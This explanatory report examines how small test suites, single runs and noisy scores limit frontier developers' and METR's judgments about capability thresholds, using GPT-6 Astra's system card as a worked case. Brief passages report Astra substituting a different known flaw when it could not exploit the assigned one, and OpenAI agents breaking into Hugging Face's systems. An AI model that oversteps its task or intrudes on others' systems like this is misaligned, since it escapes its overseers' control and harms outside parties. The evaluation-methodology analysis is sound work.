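# Small samples, single runs and noisy scores in judging whether frontier AI models cross capability thresholds

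## How does a developer decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to help a person with modest scientific training make a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models test each new model to judge whether it has reached any of these levels, and publish the results in a report that most of them call a system card. Anthropic released the first version of its policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organization that evaluates AI models, now covers the policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Lawmakers have also drawn on these policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance,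 cites California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples.

The tests behind these judgments are often small. Some contain only a few dozen problems, and the model may attempt each one once or a few times. The pass mark may also be a rough estimate. A model that scores near the mark can pass or fail by chance. How much such results can establish depends partly on statistics and partly on how closely the tests resemble the dangerous tasks they are meant to represent.

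### The thresholds in force in late 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

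| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, with the right equipment, completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat on its own |
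| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | The model finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
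| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | The model fully automates AI research, as a superhuman research agent or by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months running |

In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying these definitions in September 2026.

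Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rewritten its policy more often. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic (2026) notes in its log of policy changes that it revised CB-2 in May to track the threat more closely. Its threshold for AI research is AI that compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified in April that it means a doubling of progress in what AI systems can do, and that a doubling of researchers' productivity would not be enough. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double progress, since they may still have to wait for the same computers.

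Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", the minimal sets of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if, in reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Other levels cover cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. For AI research, the bar is either substantially accelerating AI progress over historical rates or fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm.

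Google also sets alert thresholds to warn early that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind may base an alert on test results, expert opinion or other information. An alert leads to closer analysis before any verdict.

Almost none of these definitions includes a number that a test could produce. The few numbers in them describe the pace of AI research at a company or across the field. Each developer therefore has to find something measurable to use as a proxy for the threshold.

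### One judgment from start to finish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI reached that decision.

The threat is a novice trying to make a known pathogen. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for such a person is laboratory skill, particularly the tacit knowledge that scientists pick up at the bench and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. It would be unethical to test this by asking novices to make a pathogen, so OpenAI uses proxy tasks, which are harmless or less harmful problems that require the same skills.

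TroubleshootingBench is one of its four tests for the High level. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, and changed several steps if a procedure came from a publication. For each procedure they wrote three questions. A question introduces a realistic mistake, such as a poor technique for homogenizing a sample, describes the failed result, and leaves the model to find and fix the error. That makes 156 questions. Twelve other PhD scientists also took the test, and OpenAI adopted their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its cutoff: the score it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. (OpenAI's own term is "indicative threshold".)

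Astra scored 48.44%. It refused some questions because OpenAI trains its models to decline certain biological requests, but a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. OpenAI therefore computed a second score that counts every refusal as correct, which gives a deliberately high estimate of what the model could do.

| Test | Questions | Cutoff | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
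|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra's adjusted scores passed three of the four cutoffs, but the evidence is weaker than that count makes it look. Whether Astra passed the cutoff on the tacit knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. OpenAI is also considering retiring that test and TroubleshootingBench because it suspects that both are close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates one strong model from another. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might change that decision. On four other tests, for the Critical level, Astra stayed below every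 cutoff, and OpenAI decided against that designation.

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a committee judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for this committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group is supposed to weigh all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If the model has crossed, a Safeguards Report follows, the group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. For Astra's biological capabilities, the result was a layered defense of trained refusals, automatic blocks and account bans, which OpenAI expects to frustrate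 a novice who would need help at many separate steps.

Google DeepMind follows a similar order. The chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) moves from threat modeling to capability assessment, external testing and then a conclusion. Both companies leave room for discretion in the final step. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold took judgments "more subjective than we would like".

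### Tasks, runs and sampling error

Suppose a test has ten tasks, each a single problem, such as a faulty procedure to repair. In one run, the model attempts each task once and solves six, so it scores 60%. The developer wants to know the model's true rate, which is the share of all possible problems of this kind that it would solve, averaged over many attempts. Sampling error is the difference between the 60% and that true rate, and it arises because the developer saw only ten tasks and one attempt at each.

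A confidence interval is a range that indicates how large the error in a score might be. It is computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For six successes out of ten, the Wilson interval, a standard method, runs from 31% to 83%. If the cutoff were 50%, the score of 60% would be above it, but the interval would extend far below it.

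A model's score depends partly on chance, both in which tasks are chosen and in how the model answers them. A different ten problems might have suited the model better or worse, and because language models usually pick their words partly at random, a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Two models could both average 50% on the ten tasks for different reasons. Suppose Model A always solves the same five and fails the other five. It scores 50% on every run, but another set of ten might have contained seven problems it can solve. Model B has an even chance of solving any problem anyone could write, so its score varies between runs, and falls below 30% or above 70% in roughly one run in nine. Averaging over many runs would give a close estimate of Model B's true rate, but extra runs would add nothing for Model A, which would need to be tested on more tasks.

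Real models fall somewhere between the two, and developers often repeat their runs. Astra's score of 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench cannot come from a single run with each answer marked right or wrong, because 75 correct answers out of 156 would give 48.08% and 76 would give 48.72%. OpenAI presumably averaged several runs or gave partial credit.

Software faults can also distort scores. For example, OpenAI had to correct Astra's results on a set of health questions after a misconfiguration. But this report is about chance variation and the inferences people draw from scores.

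### From the test to the world

Even a very narrow confidence interval only describes how the model performs on questions like the ones in the test. The threshold is about whether a novice with this model could create a biological threat that the same novice could not create with the tools of 2021. To conclude that from a test score, OpenAI has to assume that troubleshooting is a main obstacle, that a novice can physically carry out a correct written answer, and that older tools would not have worked as well. Adding ten thousand questions would remove almost all of the sampling error but would not test any of these assumptions.

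A perfect score can also leave a model's capability uncertain, as Astra's cybersecurity results show. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated, because the flaws were historical and might have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently published flaws and had its own experts supervise Astra's attempts on real products without giving it any ideas (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the commercial version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official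 release. It also broke into the kernel of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Those impressive demonstrations are enough, without an interval, to show that Astra can do such a thing at least once. But the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, some of them with previously unknown flaws, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still judged that Astra had reached the Critical level. That seems reasonable given what its own experts had watched, but OpenAI had to decide how far a few successes generalize and how much weight to give Astra's failures in Irregular's tests.

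### Two ways to be wrong

A developer misses a crossing when it concludes that a model is below a threshold the model has reached. The developer then releases the model without the safeguards its policy requires at that threshold, which could allow the severe harm the threshold is meant to prevent. OpenAI's procedure is vulnerable to this error because the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a capability is absent, and recommend no further action, if the automated tests stay below their cutoffs. An unluckily low score can therefore end the inquiry. OpenAI partly guards against this by testing with the strongest settings and tools available, which evaluators call elicitation, and by treating the results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

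The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which the developer treats a model as having crossed the threshold when it has not. OpenAI's response to Astra suggests how disruptive a false alarm could be. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it tightened its controls before reaching a verdict. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. Some of this was a response not to Astra but to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging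 Face. OpenAI also warned that its new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

On September 1 OpenAI decided that the alarm had been correct. If it had been false, the delays would have achieved very little. The disruption could also have been greater, because the framework's guideline for a Critical model is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

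Lowering the cutoff on a given test catches more real crossings but also raises more false alarms. Reducing both kinds of error takes better evidence, which OpenAI seeks by calling for tests with high precision (most alarms are real) and high recall (most real crossings set off an alarm). Google deliberately accepts more false alarms so that its alert thresholds go off while there is still a safety buffer. Google DeepMind may reset the alert if closer analysis shows that the model is far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable.

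## How much can a score on a few dozen tasks show?

Missed crossings and false alarms both become rarer when a test has more tasks, because the measured score usually lands closer to the model's true rate. The standard error describes how close. If an evaluator draws n unrelated tasks at random and the model attempts each one once, with a true rate of p, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

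If a model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is 10 percentage points with 25 tasks and 5 points with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

The most common 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Evaluators calculate the standard error from the observed score because they don't know the true rate. They also assume that scores from repeated tests would follow a bell curve, an assumption called the normal approximation. Both shortcuts work well with several hundred tasks and a mid-range score, but badly with few tasks or a score near 0% or 100%.

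Suppose a model's true rate is 95% and the test has 22 tasks. The model would solve all 22 in about a third of such tests. The formula would then give a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. Across all possible results, the normal interval would contain the true rate only about 67% of the time, although it is called a 95% interval.

The Wilson interval fixes most of this. It takes each possible true rate in turn, computes the standard error from that rate instead of from the score, and keeps the rate if the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. With s for the score and z for 1.96, the ends of the interval are

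(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In the example above, the Wilson interval would contain the true rate about 98% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each number of successes instead of a bell-curve approximation. It excludes a possible true rate only if that rate gives less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as low. This guarantees that the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but the interval is usually wider than the Wilson interval.

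### Ten targets out of 22

Sandbox Bench, one of the cybersecurity tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, illustrates these formulas. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of 22 programs, each in an isolated environment with a hidden "flag" that the model could recover only by breaking in. The programs resembled software in OpenAI's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Astra broke into 10 of the 22, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one.

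For Astra, s is 0.4545 and n is 22. The Wilson interval is centered at (0.4545 + 0.0873) / 1.1746, or 46.1%, and extends 19.2 points on either side.

| Result | Score | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, 10 of 22 | 45.5% | 24.6% to 66.3% | 26.9% to 65.3% | 24.4% to 67.8% |
| Sol, 1 of 22 | 4.5% | −4.2% to 13.2% | 0.8% to 21.8% | 0.1% to 22.8% |

The three methods give nearly the same interval for Astra, whose score is close to 50%. For Sol, the normal approximation gives an interval that includes negative success rates and has an upper limit that is far too low.

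Astra's level remains very uncertain. Its true rate on targets like these could be anywhere from just over one in four to nearly two in three, so any cutoff between 30% and 60% would fall inside the interval. Irregular's result of 86 challenges solved out of 226 has a Wilson interval of 32% to 45%, which is about a third as wide but required ten times as many tasks.

The evidence that Astra is better than Sol is much stronger. Both models faced the same targets, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. The comparison depends on the targets that only one of them solved. If the models were equally able, Sol would be as likely as Astra to have solved each of those. If Astra also solved Sol's one target, the count is nine to zero, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 0.4% of the time. If Astra missed it, the count is ten to one, and the probability is 1.2%.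 Luck is a poor explanation in either case, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A standard method that combines the two Wilson intervals, treating the results as independent, puts it between 16 and 61 points.

Twenty-two tasks can be enough to show that a new model has improved a great deal but too few to establish how capable it is, which is what a capability threshold usually concerns.

### Related tasks count for less

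All of these calculations treat the tasks as unrelated, but often they aren't. Fourteen of the 22 Sandbox Bench targets are parsers, programs that read a particular file format, and a model that has learned to break one parser may break the next more easily. In that case the test gives less information than 22 unrelated tasks would.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If a test has n tasks in equal groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the test is worth about

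n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. When ρ is 0, every task counts in full. When ρ is 1, a model that solves one task in a group solves all of them, and only the number of groups matters.

Another test in the same system card shows how large the effect can be. SRE-Bench contains 262 compiled programs for a model to reverse engineer, but OpenAI derived them from only 19 original programs, making about 14 versions of each by varying things like the compilation settings. If results on versions of the same program had a correlation of 0.5, the 262 tasks would provide about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the standard error would be 2.7 times as large as the simple formula gives. The true correlation could be higher or lower, so the effective sample size is between 19 and 262.

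### METR's time horizons

METR's estimates of AI capability use ten times as many tasks as Sandbox Bench, but their uncertainty has often been just as striking. METR measures how long skilled people need for each task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents typically finish several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

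The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each attempt. To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. When that is not possible, METR uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it did so for 29% of its 228 tasks.

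A model attempts each task several times, typically eight. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% on very short tasks toward 0% on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. To allow for related tasks, it weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four.

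The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which treats the collected data as a stand-in for the wider population. METR draws task families at random from its list of about 80, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Resampling the attempts has less effect than one might expect, because models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

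### Why a few long tasks decide the estimate

Most of the 228 tasks are of little direct use for estimating a strong model's horizon. With β = 0.6, which roughly matches METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, doubling a model's horizon from five hours to ten would raise its expected success rate from 92% to 95% on a five-minute task and from 43% to 53% on an eight-hour task. Long tasks are therefore more informative, but the change is still only ten points. METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error on that many tasks is 13 points, so a doubling of the horizon could easily go undetected.

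In December 2025, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is about 11 times the lower. One of the main contributors to the original time horizon paper wrote in a note for METR that the true figure might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and that people overstate how precise these estimates are.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the interval. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. However, METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

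Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reversed much of that gain. Its estimated horizon is just under 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra works at METR, but says she doesn't take the specific number literally. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of that interval comes from extending a curve beyond the data.

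### The argument over 14 tasks

Critics noticed the problem before Opus 4.6 was released. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of that year's leading models. In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but none of the six that take two to four, and METR's curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training on such material for safety reasons. If so, the company's caution about one subject would have lowered its model's score on a measure of general ability.

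The small number of tasks also makes the estimate easy to raise, because one or two extra successes could move it noticeably. METR's collaborators had published descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could train on similar problems, perhaps without thinking about METR's estimate.

The exponential growth in time horizons probably isn't a by-product of assuming a logistic curve, though the post argued that it might be. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a deliberately crude curve to the same data and still got exponential growth. Another commenter got a similar trend, with somewhat wider intervals, using a method that assumes no particular curve. The critic accepted that the logistic fit probably wasn't responsible. One of the METR paper's authors did agree that the small number of tasks was near the top of the list of reasons people misread time horizons.

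METR's main defense is that it designed the study to measure a trend across many models. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in one estimate barely changes the slope. In reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author said that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are costly. The note for METR adds that comparisons between models are somewhat tighter than the individual intervals because the models' results are correlated, a pattern also seen in Sandbox Bench.

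The evidence for the trend is good, but a developer deciding whether one model needs stronger safeguards still has to measure that model.

### How much the method itself matters

The bootstrap covers uncertainty about which tasks ended up in the suite, but not METR's choices about how to analyze them. Those choices matter more as models approach the limit of the suite. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty term that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a follow-up note, METR (2026) examined how much other defensible choices would change the results, focusing mainly on Opus 4.6.

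| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 (11 h 59 min) |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to about 9 hours |
| Leave out the tasks that are publicly available | Falls to 7 h 11 min |
| Use other reasonable curves | Falls by up to about 35% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Falls by roughly 25% to 40%, with great uncertainty |

The top row seems paradoxical because better performance on easy tasks lowers the estimate. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

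The drop from leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 scored between 0% and 50%, and Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the gain is genuine and that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

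The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. But METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis.

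Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the time-horizon scale are equally hard. They modelled a task's difficulty for AI as a flexible function of how long it takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly rises as that time goes from about two minutes to 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

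METR believes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks remains the largest source of uncertainty.

### The new suite of November 2026

By May 2026, METR had reached the limit of what the suite could measure. It added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

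On November 20, METR published results from an updated set of tasks that replaced its old suite, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the old suite, and some are more open-ended. Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The old suite could not have supported an estimate as long as a work week.

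Models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can evidently have a time horizon of a week on one kind of work and fail at another that matters just as much for automating research.

Longer tasks also make the sampling problem harder to solve. To time two successful human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 40 hours, METR would have to pay for at least 4,000 hours of skilled work, plus any failed attempts and the labor of writing the tasks.

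### Tasks that nobody drew at random

Every interval in this section assumes that the tasks are a random sample from some larger population. Nguyen and Fithian build this into their definition of a time horizon, which exists only relative to a distribution of tasks. But there is no list of all the software tasks in the world, or of all the ways to attack a hardened system. Experts write the tasks they can think of and keep those they can score and afford.

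The experts' choice of tasks can push the score in either direction. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two, which could make models look weaker than they are. But tasks that a program can score resemble those that developers train their models on, which could make models look stronger. OpenAI selects tasks partly on past results. When it revised a test of machine learning skills, it kept the most informative problems and replaced those that had become too easy. A bootstrap can't detect any of these biases, because it only resamples the tasks that the experts chose.

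Sandbox Bench shows how much a score can depend on the mix of tasks. Astra broke into four of the five runtimes (programs that execute other code), five of the 14 parsers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing network traffic. If OpenAI had included 14 runtimes and five parsers instead, and Astra had succeeded at the same rates within each group, it would have scored 64% rather than 45%, which is almost at the top of the Wilson interval.

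METR's move to the larger suite partly tests how estimates change when experts choose the tasks again. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR lists both estimates for seven models. Six of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, and one fell just below. That is a reasonable record, but the test was easy because the two suites share most of their tasks. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it called a natural consequence of having no rigid selection criteria.

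The meaning of an interval therefore depends on the question. If OpenAI only wants to know how many of those 22 programs Astra could break into during the test, the answer is ten, with no sampling error. If it wants to know how Astra would do against other software, the Wilson interval estimates how far the score could be from the true rate if the 22 programs were a random draw from the software of interest. They weren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The interval is still useful as a minimum. If it includes a cutoff even under the favorable assumption of random sampling, the score can't show which side of the cutoff the model is on.

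The interval can leave out very large uncertainties. METR's follow-up work found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation and differences in how the companies measured success may explain part of that gap, but a factor of 33 is still far larger than the factor of about two that METR's error bars have typically allowed in each direction.

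## How much can the result change from one run to the next?

If OpenAI gave Astra the same 22 Sandbox Bench programs again, Astra might break into 8 or 12 of them instead of 10. The interval around its score includes uncertainty from both this variation and the choice of programs, but it doesn't show how much comes from each. A developer needs to know this because repeating the test reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the runs.

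### Why the same model can pass and then fail

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the model should give the same output every time.

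Even a model set to always choose the most probable token can give different outputs from one run to the next. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses.

A changed token can greatly affect what an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with tools) does, because the agent rereads its earlier output before each action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, tried to add the same small feature to Django, a framework for building websites. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run planned to search for a particular piece of code, while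 the other planned to check the source code more generally. The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

Such early splits are normal. For DeepSWE-preview, another model in the study, the median split came at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0. A split has more chances to change the result in a long task. In one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the same model earned between 0% and 68% of the available points across three runs, even though the software started in the same state each time.

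The environment can change too. A live website may get a new layout between runs, or a tool may respond too slowly. Evaluators can prevent this by freezing the environment, but then every run tests the model in the same situation, which can make the score misleading. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's successful attempts at computer tasks, then had a small script repeat the same clicks and keystrokes without any input from the screen. On OSWorld, a test with fixed starting states, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, their own test, which varies the data, the visual theme and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%.

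### What a seed fixes

Software makes its "random" choices with a generator that starts from a number called a seed. The same seed produces the same sequence of random draws. If the model's probabilities and the environment's responses are also the same, the run will repeat exactly.

The seed has no effect on rounding, on how the server groups requests or on the timing of tools. Fixing it makes a result easier to reproduce, even a lucky one, but doesn't make the result more typical. To learn how much scores vary, an evaluator has to use several seeds. Some evaluators use the word more loosely. In OpenAI's account of ExploitBench, a "seed" is one of the model's five attempts at a task.

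### How far scores move

In the largest of these studies, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three openly available models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, or 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce it.

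A difference of two points between two systems could therefore easily be noise. According to the study, an evaluator would need about nine runs of each system, at the median level of variation, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that small. Detecting a one-point difference would take 36 runs of each, but a ten-point difference would usually show up with one run of each.

These figures are for 500 tasks. With only 50 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation between runs would be about three times as large, or nearly five points.

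An average can also look steady while the results on individual tasks change. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of an early programming agent on 300 tasks. The agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% in every run, yet it solved almost a third of the tasks at least once. The close agreement was probably partly luck. Given how often the agent solved a task in one run and failed it in another, the scores should have had a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, but it was only 0.5. Six runs are too few to measure run-to-run variation well.

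### When more runs help and when only more tasks do

Suppose an evaluator draws n unrelated tasks at random and the model attempts each one K times. Each task has its own true success rate for that model. The variance between tasks measures how much those rates differ. The variance within tasks measures how unpredictable the model is on a given task, and for a task with success rate p it equals p(1 − p), averaged over the tasks. Then

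variance of the mean score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. On a pass/fail test, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is now the average success rate. With one run per task, the formula therefore reduces to the simple one for the standard error of a score.

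Two models can both average 50% but differ in how consistent they are. The consistent model solves half of all tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, while the erratic model solves half of them 70% of the time and the other half 30%.

| Test | Total attempts | Standard error, consistent model | Standard error, erratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
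| 50 tasks, 10 runs each | 500 | 6.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 6.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

For the consistent model, 450 extra attempts at the same tasks help less than 50 attempts at new ones. For the erratic model, running the original tasks ten times helps more than doubling the number of tasks. If new tasks took no effort to write, it would always be best to use each attempt on a new one. But an expert may need days to write a task, while another run takes only computing time.

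The choice of tasks adds little or no error if the evaluator cares only about these particular tasks or wants to compare two models on them. Extra runs then remove most of the remaining error. Bjarnason and colleagues could therefore calculate how many runs they needed from run-to-run variation alone.

Real tests vary in how much of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. In the SWE-bench study, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Squaring that deviation and multiplying by the 500 tasks gives a variance within tasks of about 0.11, roughly half the total of 0.23. Averaging ten runs would therefore cut the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6, but more runs could not bring it much below 1.5. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, variance within tasks was only about a quarter of the total.

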